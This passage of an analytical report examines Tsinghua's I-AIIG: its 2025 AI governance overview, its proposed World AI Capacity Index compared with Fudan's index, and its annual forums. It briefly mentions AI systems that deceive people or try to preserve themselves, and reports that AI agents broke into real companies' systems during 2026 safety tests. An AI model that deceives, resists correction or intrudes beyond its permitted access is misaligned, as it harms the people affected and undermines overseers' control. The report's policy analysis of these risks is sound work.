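I-AIIG has a good case at the international level. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. I-AIIG points out that both can only advise and depend on the goodwill of member states. It finds that the G20 produced little beyond principles. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park led to voluntary commitments, and the Paris summit of February 2025 weakened their original focus on safety. Groups led by developing countries, such as BRICS and the African Union, want to help their members build up AI but lack money and infrastructure. Readers can check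 most of this, and I-AIIG deserves some credit for including the UN and BRICS in its criticism, since China's government favours both.

The verdict fits national governments less well. The overview itself covers South Korea's AI Basic Act, which imposes special rules on "high-impact" systems, and the European Union's AI Act. Both are laws, so companies can't dismiss them as they might a summit declaration. I-AIIG could still make the separate criticism that legislators are too slow.

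The overview's claim that the gap between AI and its governance is widening has a more basic problem. The institute would have to measure both at two different dates to show this, and it measures neither. It also says AI governance lacks a common "yardstick", which is why its fourth recommendation is to create indicators. Without one, the claim is an informed impression, though it may well be correct given how quickly agents arrived and how little agreement the summits produced.

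### Four contradictions

I-AIIG blames the gap on four "structural contradictions". One is the mismatch between fast-changing AI and stable rules, the familiar case for agile governance.

Another is the mistaken belief that development and governance are opposites, so a country must grow first and regulate later. The institute is partly right. Xue's example of the car shows that insurance and traffic rules can help a technology spread. But the conflict is sometimes real. If a safety test delays a new model by three months, its developer loses three months of sales and perhaps its lead over a rival.

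The institute's most persuasive explanation is competition between countries. When governments treat AI as a weapon in a strategic contest, they loosen rules at home to move faster, and abroad they seek allies and favourable standards instead of rules that bind everyone. Each government might prefer common limits but fear being the only one to respect them. This would explain why summits keep ending in voluntary statements even when most participants are worried. It also explains much of the belief that growth must come first. The institute's own position on competition had changed. Its 2021 COVID-19 report ended by recommending AI in government as a way to raise "overall national competitiveness".

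The remaining contradiction is that tools for governing AI lag behind the problems. I-AIIG says regulators lack good assessment methods and have no agreed way to turn broad principles into standards. Better tools would help a government that wants to regulate more than one that has decided not to, so if the institute is right about competition, they can solve only part of the problem.

### China, the United States and Europe

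The overview treats the three main powers differently. I-AIIG says the United States made AI central to great-power competition and sought to secure its technological dominance by relaxing regulation, investing in computing and exporting American technology. It says Europe tried to catch up in development while enforcing the AI Act, a combination that "presents balancing challenges", and then simplified its rules to help companies. It says China "integrates" development with governance and calls for a narrower gap between rich and poor countries, and it reports no difficulty in China's approach.

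Much of the description of the United States is fair, since Washington's own plan had "winning" the race in its title. But I-AIIG leaves out the plan's instruction that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Its account of China is selective too. At the Melbourne Forum, as I-AIIG reported in *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025 Opens* (2025), the Chinese scientist Gong Ke described the "AI+" plan as making AI a core driver of the economy, with targets for its widespread use by 2027. Like the American plan, this is a policy for development. The overview also omits China's binding rules on generative AI, which would be better evidence of governance than a diplomatic initiative.

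I-AIIG blames competition for weakening cooperation without naming any country. Yet it says that competing nations tend towards "regulatory deregulation", a phrase it uses earlier for the United States and Europe. It contrasts their attitude with a view of AI as a "public good". Four months earlier, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had called AI an "international public good" in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Readers could easily conclude that China is not one of the competing nations.

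Some foreigners who work with the institute see the three powers in a similar way. According to I-AIIG, John Higgins of the International AI Governance Association said at the July event in Shanghai that the United States was fixated on winning, Europe was holding discussions and China was building frameworks. Xiao Qian took a similar view a year later in an article for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, *China's vision for global AI governance: From principles to practice* (Xiao, 2026). But China's action plan is a statement of intentions, so I-AIIG's criticism of non-binding initiatives should apply to it too.

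I-AIIG applies the same double standard to companies in the overview. It says voluntary efforts by the technology community have failed to produce enforceable limits. But when Chinese companies signed a voluntary safety commitment at WAIC in 2025, the institute described it as progress from principles to "practical implementation". CnAISDA, which has ties to I-AIIG, hosted the signing.

### What the institute recommends

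To help rules keep up with technology, I-AIIG recommends regulatory sandboxes and "pre-emptive" standards. Engineers and regulators would agree on pre-emptive standards for safety, ethics and fairness while a technology is still in development, so that developers can build the requirements in, which is cheaper than changing a finished product. However, they would have to set these standards when, by the institute's own account, they know least about the risks. If many products come to depend on an early standard, it may be harder to change than an ordinary regulation. A standard for how to test and report on a model is therefore safer than one that fixes its design.

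The institute recommends that rival governments look for "anchors", subjects on which they still have a common interest. It suggests safety, basic science and alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). It says governments should hold regular talks on these subjects and keep them separate from areas of competition.

The institute has complained of too many meetings, but the regular talks it proposes between two rivals about one technical danger may achieve something that a summit of many countries can't. I-AIIG doesn't say which research countries could share without helping a competitor, although any real agreement would have to settle this. This is difficult because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, and a government that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities may reveal what its own models can do.

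The third recommendation is to give scientists and companies a larger role, with scientists and industry bodies helping to set technical standards, ethical norms and red lines. I-AIIG points to the *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and to a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Shanghai in July 2025 on AI that deceives people or tries to preserve itself. It also wants companies to turn their voluntary safety frameworks into procedures that others can audit and verify.

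The demand for audits is a change from 2021, when the institute praised companies for coming forward and asked for no outside check on their work. Audits are also the most practical of these proposals, because an auditor can find out whether a company has done what it promised. But I-AIIG doesn't say who would choose the auditors, what access they would have or what would happen if a company did badly. It intends the audits to supplement government regulation, so their effect depends largely on whether a regulator would act on the results.

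### Shared infrastructure

*Advancing Inclusive Global AI Development through Jointly Built and Shared AI Infrastructure*, the institute's other report of November 2025, proposes that countries build AI infrastructure together and share it. According to the overview, good computing resources are scarce and increasingly divided along geopolitical lines, and many developing countries can't afford their own. A country without the money for advanced chips, or the electricity to run them, could still use a shared data centre.

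Sharing computing power might also leave such a country dependent on others. The risk would depend largely on who owned the machines, whose law governed the data and who could cut off access in a dispute. This applies whether the builder is Chinese or American. Countries that pool their computing power still have to find enough electricity, which the overview treats as an equally serious limit.

### A more hopeful view in 2026

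The institute used the title "From Consensus to Action" again for its WAIC forum in July 2026. According to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), Xue said the main question was now how to govern AI in practice, rather than whether to govern it. At the same event Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, launched a safety framework for AI agents. It addresses a danger that the 2025 overview had only described, and proposes ways to assess what agents can do, classify the threats and choose a policy response.

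In October 2026 Xue wrote that global AI governance had moved that year from forming a consensus to building institutions. He had some grounds for this, since the UN had held its first Global Dialogue, its scientific panel had published its first report, and a new World AI Cooperation Organization was being formed. But in 2025 I-AIIG had been more concerned about the institutions' lack of power than about a shortage of them. It had warned that the UN bodies would have limited influence without the power to make or enforce decisions, and the meeting and report did not give them that power.

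## How does it propose to measure AI governance?

I-AIIG wants to judge AI governance by published indicators that can be compared across countries, an approach it calls "measurable" governance. It argued for this in the last recommendation of its 2025 overview. In July 2026 it presented a first attempt at such a measure, the World AI Capacity Index.

I-AIIG argues that the lack of a "yardstick", mentioned in the overview, scatters money and effort and leaves companies unsure what regulators will expect of them. The institute thinks an index would help in four ways.

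The index would give governments a shared set of facts. I-AIIG believes that rivals misjudge each other partly because they lack information, and that objective benchmarks would make such mistakes less likely. For example, an American official who thinks China has no binding rules on AI could check the index. But the most dangerous misjudgements probably concern things that governments and companies hide, such as military systems and unreleased models, and an index built on public data can't reveal those.

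The index would also help a government find its own weak spots. I-AIIG gives "strong technology, weak regulation" and "advanced governance but insufficient innovation" as examples of possible diagnoses. This may be the best reason to have an index, because a ministry that learns its country has hundreds of AI companies and hardly anyone able to inspect them knows roughly what to do next.

I-AIIG also hopes to redirect investment. Money flows into AI development because the returns are high and easy to see, while governance and international cooperation cost a lot and pay off slowly. The institute expects public scores to push governments to spend more on governance, and to attract private capital to safety technology, common standards and capacity-building. A poor score might well embarrass a government into acting, but it is harder to see why it would sway private investors, since it doesn't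 make safety products more profitable.

The remaining purpose is interoperability, or making different countries' rules work together. Common criteria would show where rules conflict, and governments could then accept each other's standards. Xiao has described the alternative, in which every country writes its own rules and companies pay to comply with each set. But two countries could both score 70 for regulation and still have incompatible rules, so they would have to compare their safety tests directly before accepting each other's.

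*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine existing indexes, including a Global Index on Responsible AI and a Government AI Readiness Index. Governments have not agreed on a common index, and they will not all automatically accept a new one from a Chinese university.

### The World AI Capacity Index

Xue presented the index as a "consultation draft" at the institute's WAIC forum in 2026. I-AIIG defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. The index has six dimensions:

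- knowledge creation
- technology diffusion
- value generation
- strategic governance
- regulatory capacity
- adaptive learning

Judging by their names, the first three concern development and the others concern governance. "Adaptive learning" may be another term for agile governance, but I-AIIG doesn't explain it.

The overview called for a way to evaluate governance, but the new index evaluates capacity and treats governance as one part of it. The definition ends in "value" and doesn't mention preventing harm. A country could turn its chips and engineers into a great deal of value and still have no way to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The regulatory capacity dimension might capture that failure, depending on its indicators.

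The draft uses data from 92 countries. I-AIIG reports that their capabilities differ widely and that AI development continues to outpace governance in many of them. It also finds that regulatory institutions and participation in international standard-setting are unevenly spread. I-AIIG recommends more compatible rules, more cooperation and more sharing of capacity, which is similar to what it recommended before it had an index.

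I-AIIG's account includes no indicators, weights or rankings, so outsiders can't yet check the method or the findings. This matters because the institute says it has combined development and governance in a single model.

### What a combined score can hide

Suppose there are two countries, Northland and Southland, both invented for this example. Northland has excellent laboratories and a weak regulator, and Southland is the reverse. Each gets a score out of 100 for development and another for governance. If development has weight *w*, a number between 0 and 1, the combined score is

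*w* × development + (1 − *w*) × governance.

| Invented country | Development | Governance | Combined, equal weights | Combined, 40% development and 60% governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 |
| Southland | 55 | 70 | 62.5 | 64 |

Northland ranks first with equal weights, but Southland ranks first once governance counts for 60 percent, although nothing has changed in either country. The order reverses when the weight on development falls below about 46 percent. No fact about the world determines whether the right weight is 45 percent or 50, so the ranking depends on the judgment of whoever sets it.

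The combined score also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A third country with 65 for both development and governance would tie with Northland under equal weights, but the two countries would need different advice. Index-makers can limit this by multiplying the two scores and taking the square root, which penalises imbalance. Northland then gets 60 and Southland about 62, so Southland ranks higher even with equal weights.

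I-AIIG could avoid most of the problem by publishing separate scores for the six dimensions. Its goal of diagnosis also requires separate scores, because a single number can't show a pattern such as "strong technology, weak regulation".

### A comparable index from Fudan

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released a similar index at the same conference, a day before Xue presented his. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* scores 40 economies on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, each worth a quarter of the total. The United States came first with 77.5 points and China second with 71.4. The average was 39.3.

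Unlike I-AIIG, the Fudan team has made its method public. Its full report in Chinese, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), lists all 37 indicators and their sources. The researchers also state that some national figures are estimates and that they filled in missing figures from similar cases. The index includes a lot that isn't governance, such as supercomputers, connected devices and renewable power. Under the team's averaging rules, renewable power capacity makes up one thirty-sixth of the total, two-thirds of the weight given to the number of AI incidents, which makes up one twenty-fourth.

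The United States would keep its overall lead under moderately different weights. It is far ahead on capability, with 95.9, while China leads on inclusiveness by 75.1 to 60.4 and on responsibility by 78.0 to 77.2. Those two measures now make up half the total. China would overtake the United States only if their share rose above about 72 percent, with capability and sustainability splitting the rest equally.

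The choice of what to measure seems to matter more. On the day of the Fudan release, a Chinese government research institute published an index of AI innovation that covers 46 countries with 41 indicators. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (Liu, 2026) reports scores of 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China, a gap nearly three times as wide as Fudan's. Points on different scales aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a wider gap from an index that gives less credit for sharing technology with poorer countries.

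### Is development really outpacing governance?

The Fudan method also helps to show why I-AIIG's main finding is hard to establish. The Fudan team converts each indicator to a scale on which the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

The team first takes logarithms of some indicators so that a few very large values don't dominate the rest. With or without this step, the score describes a country's position relative to the others, so if every country doubled its number of AI inspectors, no country's score for inspectors would change.

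Such scores can't show whether rules are keeping up with technology. The median country in the Fudan index scores about 22 for capability and about 47 for responsibility, which would suggest that governance is far ahead of development, the opposite of what I-AIIG reports. But the capability score is low largely because the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else, and it doesn't measure whether a typical country's rules are adequate for the AI its people use.

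I-AIIG may have used a better method, but if it used a similar one, its finding that development outpaces governance could simply reflect how it scaled the data. A sounder test would use a fixed standard, such as the share of high-risk AI systems that a regulator has inspected, and repeat it every few years.

### Counting laws and counting results

Counting laws is much easier than finding out whether anyone enforces them. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which relies on a panel of experts to set its weights, includes AI legislation passed among its 42 indicators, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The Fudan team uses entries in an OECD policy database for part of its score. A government could raise its score on a simple count of laws by passing five short laws instead of one long one, and its score would not fall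 if it ignored them all.

Xiao writes that governance succeeds when countries build institutions able to carry out their declarations, and the index's regulatory capacity dimension seems to follow from that view. Capacity is a better measure than the number of laws, but it doesn't show whether the laws are enforced, because a well-staffed regulator may have orders to leave a favoured company alone.

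Researchers could instead try to count results. The Fudan team lowers a country's score for AI incidents, and notes that the 2025 edition of another Chinese-made index, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, also tracks them. But an incident enters a database only if somebody reports it, so a country with a free press and active regulators can look more dangerous than one where newspapers don't report incidents. China ranked first in the world on the Fudan index's "trustworthiness" section, where the incident count is one of three indicators. Combining incident reports with independent inspections could reduce the bias, but few countries carry out enough inspections to compare.

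### Who holds the yardstick?

I-AIIG has openly offered its support to China's diplomacy, so it is natural to suspect that its index may flatter China. Its programme for the launch event, *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026), also lists Huawei, one of China's largest technology companies, as co-organiser. Huawei sells AI infrastructure abroad and so has an interest in how countries measure their need for it, though nothing suggests that the company influenced the index.

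None of the other Chinese indices simply puts China first. Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024) reported that an earlier AI governance index, published by Chinese research centres in 2024, ranked China second of 14 countries with 68.5 points, just behind the United States.

National interest more likely enters through the choice of what to count. The Fudan researchers write that their four dimensions closely match China's own ideas about global AI governance, and conclude that the results reveal a "Chinese approach" from which others can learn. A test that builds in a country's policies is likely to favour that country. The researchers reply that older indices favour rich countries by concentrating on technical and economic strength. They have a point, since a ranking by computing power isn't neutral either. The best protection is to publish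 everything, so that people who disagree with the choices can make their own and see how the results change.

Governments and newspapers will treat a published index as a league table. China Daily's article on the Fudan results, *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), put China's place in the headline. I-AIIG has good reason to be careful with rankings, because it blames competition between nations for much of the weakness of AI governance. It could report each country's strengths and weaknesses without an overall rank, although journalists would probably work one out.

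### Where frontier AI fits

None of the 37 Fudan indicators covers how frontier developers test or control their models. A country scores higher for producing more leading models, and a developer skipping a safety test doesn't lower the country's score unless an incident follows. I-AIIG's six dimensions don't obviously cover this either.

National scores are a poor way to measure the safety of the most capable AI systems, because a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build those systems. These companies' safety practices would be a tiny part of any table of 92 countries, though a serious failure at one company could harm people in all of those countries.

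I-AIIG could reply that most of those countries will never train a frontier model. Xiao argues that for many developing countries, uses of AI in health care, education and farming are often more immediate than debates about frontier models. That is a fair defence of an index of national capacity, but a less convincing one of measurable governance as a whole, because the 2025 overview also identified loss of control and unenforceable company promises as problems. Measuring progress on those would require grading companies as well as countries. Useful indicators might include whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release, and whether it has ever delayed a release because of what they found. The audits of company safety frameworks that I-AIIG already recommends could supply much of the data.

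## What happens at the forums it hosts?

The Forum brings officials, academics and company executives together near the end of each year, and the institute runs a shorter event each July at WAIC in Shanghai. Foreigners who want to work with I-AIIG tend to make contact at these events. In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, written before their Carnegie study with Singer, Elmgren and Guest looked for Chinese bodies that foreign AI safety institutes could usefully talk to. They recommended I-AIIG for international cooperation only, and the Forum was one of their main examples of its work.

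| Date and place | Theme | Hosts | Attendance | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 December 2020, Beijing | International AI Cooperation and Governance in the Post-COVID World | Tsinghua | 70 guests, over 200 online participants | White paper |
| 4–5 December 2021, Beijing and online | To Build a Balanced and Inclusive AI Governance System | Tsinghua | Over 70 experts, over 500 participants | Outcome report |
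| 9–10 December 2022, online | AI Governance and International Cooperation for a Resilient Future | Tsinghua | Not given | Outcome report |
| 8–9 December 2023, Hong Kong | Developing a Global Framework for AI Governance | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), Tsinghua | Over 50 experts, about 400 people on the first day | Outcome report |
| 2–3 December 2024, Singapore | International Cooperation on AI Governance | National University of Singapore (NUS), Tsinghua, HKUST | Over 60 experts | Outcome report |
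| 26–28 November 2025, Melbourne | Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits? | University of Melbourne, Tsinghua, NUS, HKUST | Nearly 100 experts | Outcome report |
| 2 December 2026, Hong Kong | A trustworthy, safe and inclusive AI future in the age of human-AI symbiosis | HKUST, Tsinghua, NUS | Not given | Research released at the event |

The attendance figures come from the organisers and don't all measure the same thing. "Experts" seems to mean mostly the people on the programme. For Singapore, I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2024 Opens* (2024) reports over 60 experts, while the outcome report, Koh, Norhashim and colleagues' *International AI Coorperation and Governance Forum*, lists four keynote speakers and 53 panellists. I-AIIG also claims 3 million livestream views for 2021, but one person can account for several views and may leave after a minute. So the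 table can't show whether the audience has grown.

### From Beijing to four universities

I-AIIG hosted the first Forum by itself, with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) as its international supporter. The theme was the world after COVID-19. According to Tsinghua University, the opening speakers included the head of the ITU, a UN under-secretary-general and officials from three Chinese ministries. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group known for its warnings about advanced AI, also took part.

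According to UNDP's *Tsinghua AI Forum* (2021), experts at the second Forum agreed that the world needed a platform on AI governance open to governments and everyone else with a stake in it. The UN decided to create something similar, its Global Dialogue, in 2025. The Forum deserves little credit for this, since the idea was already circulating at the UN. Other contributions were less specific. Song and Luan reported in *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (2021) that Yao wanted AI theorists to work on powerful algorithms, computing power and privacy protection.

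In 2022 the Forum took place entirely online. The list of supporters in I-AIIG's *About the Forum* had grown to include UNESCO, UN Women, the International Labour Organization and the Center for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group based in Geneva.

A year later the Forum left Beijing, and it has not returned since. HKUST became joint host, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, saw the move as a way to use Hong Kong's position as a bridge between China and the rest of the world. The guests HKUST listed included a deputy director of the central government's liaison office in Hong Kong, a deputy commissioner of China's foreign ministry, the EU's representative in the city, and diplomats from Brazil and South Africa. NUS joined as a host the following year, and Melbourne the year after that.

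Joint hosting changed the programme as well as the location. In Singapore, I-AIIG was one of five organisations that ran panels. Melbourne added a talk on AI and Indigenous languages and a technical panel made up entirely of its own computer scientists. A Chinese institute that wants foreigners to trust its conference probably gains from giving up some control over it. Sharing control also means that I-AIIG deserves only part of the credit or blame for what people say there.

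### Frontier AI in Hong Kong, 2023

The 2023 Forum met five weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. On its second day, Concordia AI chaired a three-hour session on the safety of frontier AI. HKUST's *Schedule* (2023) shows that a session on sustainable development ran at the same time. Concordia AI's summary, *Concordia AI at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2023*, calls the Forum "arguably the most significant governance-focused AI conference in China", though Concordia AI is not a neutral judge because it chaired a session there.

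That morning Yoshua Bengio had spoken by video link on whether democratic governance or "techno-libertarianism" should manage the risks of frontier AI. The afternoon began with a discussion of what scientists and developers could do about these risks. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic described his company's safety levels, under which a model with more dangerous abilities requires stricter security and a heavier burden of proof before the company goes ahead. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, argued that people need to understand both how language models work and how fast they are improving.

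Zhou Bowen of Tsinghua predicted that aligning a model would one day take more computing power than training it, and concluded that spending on alignment should rise. If he is right, companies will have to plan for safety work from the start, because a company with a fixed supply of chips would have to train smaller models to leave enough computing power for alignment.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge questioned whether developers should publish frontier models for anyone to download. He thought neither full openness nor full secrecy guaranteed safety, and wanted some form of oversight either way. The panel agreed more about testing, saying that evaluations matter and that the existing ones were not good enough. Some panellists added that frontier AI helped attackers more than defenders, so developers would need several layers of protection.

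When the discussion moved to governments, Gao Qiqi, a political scientist from Shanghai, argued that technical alignment can't replace governance and that outsiders should audit the companies. Gao disagrees with anyone who treats safety as an engineering problem. A model can do exactly what its developer intends and still harm people the developer never consulted.

Angela Zhang of the University of Hong Kong said that tension between countries was leading them to regulate AI too little. She and Chen Qi of CISS both wanted politicians to talk less about competition, including export controls, and more about common interests. Their diagnosis is plausible, and I-AIIG made much the same one two years later. But export controls are an American policy aimed largely at China, so following their advice would require more of Washington than of Beijing. An American official might also argue that restricting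 advanced chips is a safety measure. Michael Frank, from a Washington think tank, was on the panel, but Concordia AI's summary records no reply from him on this point, only his general view that cooperation was still possible.

The session closed with the release of a draft report in Chinese, *Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety*, which I-AIIG wrote with Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Lab and another Tsinghua centre. It set out practices that developers could adopt and surveyed relevant policies in China and abroad. The practices were voluntary, but steps that a company can take right away are more useful than another declaration that AI should be safe, and Chinese engineers could read these in their own language.

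### High-risk uses in Singapore, 2024

Simon Chesterman, a vice provost of NUS, opened the next Forum by saying that discussions of AI governance were too narrow, because they concentrated on the United States, Europe and China, and too shallow, because they stopped at principles.

Koh and colleagues begin the outcome report by calling for an international framework to regulate "high-risk scenarios". The safety panel named autonomous driving, health care and critical infrastructure, where a system's decisions directly affect people's lives. Xue sat on the panel with the technical chief of Britain's AI safety institute, the director of Singapore's, and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. An official from the EU's AI Office sent a video.

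The panel on international cooperation favoured regulating uses of AI rather than algorithms, so as not to discourage innovation. Under this approach, a model has to meet strict conditions when a hospital uses it for diagnosis, but not when it is used to write advertisements. The safety panel also discussed global "red lines", thresholds of risk that no system should cross, and the danger of models that deceive people. Both are harder to address by regulating uses. A general model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous before anyone has declared a use for it, and a person who misuses it won't declare that use.

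A separate panel on testing showed why regulating models isn't enough either. A model can pass rigorous checks at its developer and still do harm when another company connects it to bad data or builds it into an unsuitable product. Governments therefore need rules for both models and products, and somebody has to decide who is responsible for a failure that arises from combining the two. The panellists suggested independent certification, tests in the setting where people will use the product, monitoring after release, and insurance. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to charge careless companies more, but it needs records of past accidents to set sensible prices, and there are none for the worst risks.

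Another panel warned that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date as developers change their training data, and that researchers still work largely by trial and error. The panellists wanted automated tests that change with the models, and eventually a theory of when and why a system fails. They also doubted that everyone could agree on a single benchmark, since the right answer to an ethical question differs from place to place.

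Guo Yike, the provost of HKUST, gave the best example of this last problem, because his team had faced it while building a language model for Hong Kong. Aligning the model with the values of OpenAI's GPT models might conflict with Chinese national policy, while aligning it with Beijing's standards might undermine the "two systems" half of "one country, two systems", the arrangement that gives Hong Kong its own laws. Guo said the team had worked on this with government officials, but the outcome report doesn't explain what they decided.

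In his own keynote, Xue said that international governance had deficits in legitimacy, fairness and effectiveness. He proposed a stronger UN role, a fund to help poorer countries with education and infrastructure, and closer cooperation between standards bodies. He also released a report by the institute, *Promoting AI Governance under the Principles of Extensive Consultation and Joint Contribution*, whose title includes a stock phrase from Chinese diplomacy.

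The outcome report is clear and covers a lot of ground, but its record of the nine panel sessions has a serious weakness, which is that it doesn't show who said what. Koh and colleagues attribute the opening remarks and keynotes to their speakers, but credit panel remarks only to "the panel" or its members in general. A reader learns that someone proposed red lines, but can't tell whether Tang, whose company might have to obey them, agreed with the British official sitting beside him. Agreement between the two would have been news. Concordia AI's summary of the 2023 session is shorter on each point but much more informative, because it usually names the person who made it.

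The safety panel also said it expected to see, by the end of 2025, a universally accepted definition of AI safety, a joint global safety project, and systematic ways to deal with chemical, biological and cyber risks. There was still no universally accepted definition when the year ended.

Some of the most specialised work happened in private on the second day, when Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, held a closed workshop for over 20 specialists from more than six countries. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety and Risk Management Workshop in Singapore summary*, the participants tried to find common ground on how to test models for safety. The published notes don't attribute remarks to anyone, which is reasonable here because people speak more freely when nobody can quote them.

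### Melbourne and the return to Hong Kong

According to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025), Stuart Russell, who sits on the institute's academic committee, warned in Melbourne that if people keep deploying AI systems they don't understand, serious accidents will follow, "perhaps on the scale of Chernobyl". He set out three policy options: governments could regulate AI as they do other products, they could oversee high-risk systems as they do medicines and nuclear power, or developers could redesign AI from the ground up so that others can verify what it will do.

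Jeannie Paterson, a co-director of Melbourne's centre for AI and digital ethics, asked the audience to consider "real and present risks" such as harm to young people's mental health and the loss of jobs. The two positions are compatible in principle, but the same few regulators have to divide their time between them. Chesterman found it odd that developers keep building products they warn may threaten humanity, and that they welcome regulation in general but resist specific rules.

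Frontier safety got less panel time in 2025 than in 2023, when a three-hour session included Anthropic and xAI. I-AIIG's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2026) gave AI safety one hour. The speakers were a corporate and legal affairs director from Microsoft, a public policy scholar from Tsinghua and two people from Australian universities, one of them a manager of learning technologies. Globethics, the Swiss foundation that also works with I-AIIG in Geneva, chaired the panel. The organisers wanted the panel to produce a shared map of the most pressing safety risks with proposed responses, which was ambitious for five people in an hour. Other panels covered universities, AI literacy, industry, human development and models for less widely spoken languages. These topics suited a Forum about who benefits from AI. Russell's speech addressed the larger dangers,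 but nobody from a government safety institute was there to respond.

The 2026 Forum took place in Hong Kong on 2 December. HKUST (2026) announced it as a meeting on AI in the age of "human-AI symbiosis". In *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, Xie (2026) reports that HKUST's council chair, Harry Shum, said the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do. Shum wanted general principles broken down into clear laws, responsibilities and working standards. Hong Kong's justice secretary, Paul Lam, presented the city as a place where China and other countries could discuss AI governance.

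*“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (Feng, 2026) describes two high-level dialogues and four thematic sessions. One dialogue was about the state of global governance and the other about AI literacy and how people's thinking develops. Other subjects included law, education and the welfare of children. Yang Bin, who chairs I-AIIG's management committee, spoke mostly about Tsinghua's work on teaching, including helping to create more than 70,000 AI-assisted courses at Chinese universities.

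Neither report mentions a session on frontier AI, though there may have been one, since short news articles leave things out. But in 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of real companies during safety tests, and one would have expected a conference on AI governance to discuss this prominently enough for a reporter to notice.

### The July forums in Shanghai

I-AIIG has held its own forum at WAIC every year since 2023. These events are shorter than the Forum and closer to Chinese industry and officials, and the institute uses them for launches.

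The high point in July 2025 was a conversation between Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington. Mundie recalled how informal Chinese–American talks on AI began. He expected AI to grow from a tool into something more like a partner, and wanted the two countries to build a stable framework for cooperation. Cui urged both sides to give up zero-sum thinking. Neither man held office, so they could agree more easily than their governments could, and I-AIIG doesn't report that they discussed chips, military AI or any other subject on which agreement would require concessions.

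One speaker, Nicole Wong, an adviser to Malaysia's deputy prime minister, said that deepfakes, AI scams and attacks on infrastructure cross borders easily, while the rules against them differ between countries.

The 2026 event had more prominent guests, including a former president of Mongolia and Alexander De Croo, the head of UNDP, who said that people should judge AI by whether it improves health care, schooling and farming. Besides the capacity index and the institute's other launches, a Chinese testing company and the International AI Governance Association introduced a programme to rate the safety of AI in cars. This may be one of the more practical results, because buyers and insurers can use a rating even if no government requires it. All five panellists in the discussion of how China can contribute to global governance came from Tsinghua, Huawei or the testing company, so there was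 no foreigner to say which Chinese contributions other countries wanted.

By I-AIIG's own numbers, its 2026 WAIC forum was smaller than its 2025 one, though the institute calls it its "largest and most successful WAIC forum to date". Over 500 people registered on site in 2025 and nearly half a million watched the livestream. In 2026, more than 300 attended and the event drew over 150,000 online views. Some of the people who registered in 2025 may have left early, and the livestreams may have run on different platforms, but these differences probably don't explain such large gaps. The 2026 forum did launch more reports and programmes, which may be what the institute meant. The mistake is minor, but it suggests that readers should check I-AIIG's other claims about its own success where they can.

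### Are the meetings worth holding?

The Forum has produced a white paper, a series of outcome reports and now a book. I-AIIG released the white paper on the first Forum during the G20 summit in 2021. The institute's website dates the report on the 2022 Forum to May 2024, though this may only be the upload date. I-AIIG's *Summary Report of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2023 (Draft)* (2023) is dated March 2023, nine months before the Forum took place, which must be a mistake. The next two reports appeared within three months of the events.

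Xue and Guo's book, *Developing a Global Framework for AI Governance*, draws on the discussions of 2022 to 2024. Its five chapters follow the main sessions of the 2023 programme almost exactly. An American bookseller listed the hardback (2026) at $159.99, a price for university libraries. The Singapore report is free, so it would be a better choice for an official in a poorer country, the sort of reader the institute says it wants to help.

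The forums' outcomes aren't binding, since participants come as experts, executives or guests, and even the officials among them don't come to negotiate. This is also an advantage, because an engineer from Zhipu AI and a British safety official can discuss red lines in Singapore without first having to settle relations between their governments. Chen Qi argued more generally in 2023 that communities of experts had to keep working together from the bottom up. These contacts would also help in a crisis, because people on both sides would already know how to reach each other.

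Such contacts have led to at least one lasting result. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, addressed the Forum in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between the last two, at the WAIC event in July 2025, he announced an agreement with I-AIIG to lay the foundation for a UN centre on AI, and the UNU Hub opened at the institute the following April. The meetings surely helped, though they may not have been decisive. But the result is a partnership for the host rather than a rule that makes AI safer.

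The criticism that is hardest to answer comes from I-AIIG itself. In its 2025 overview, the institute complained that so many meetings had created "an illusion of action". It dated the overview from Melbourne, where Xue was scheduled to release a report at a conference. If the overview was that report, the conference was where he was to present this criticism.

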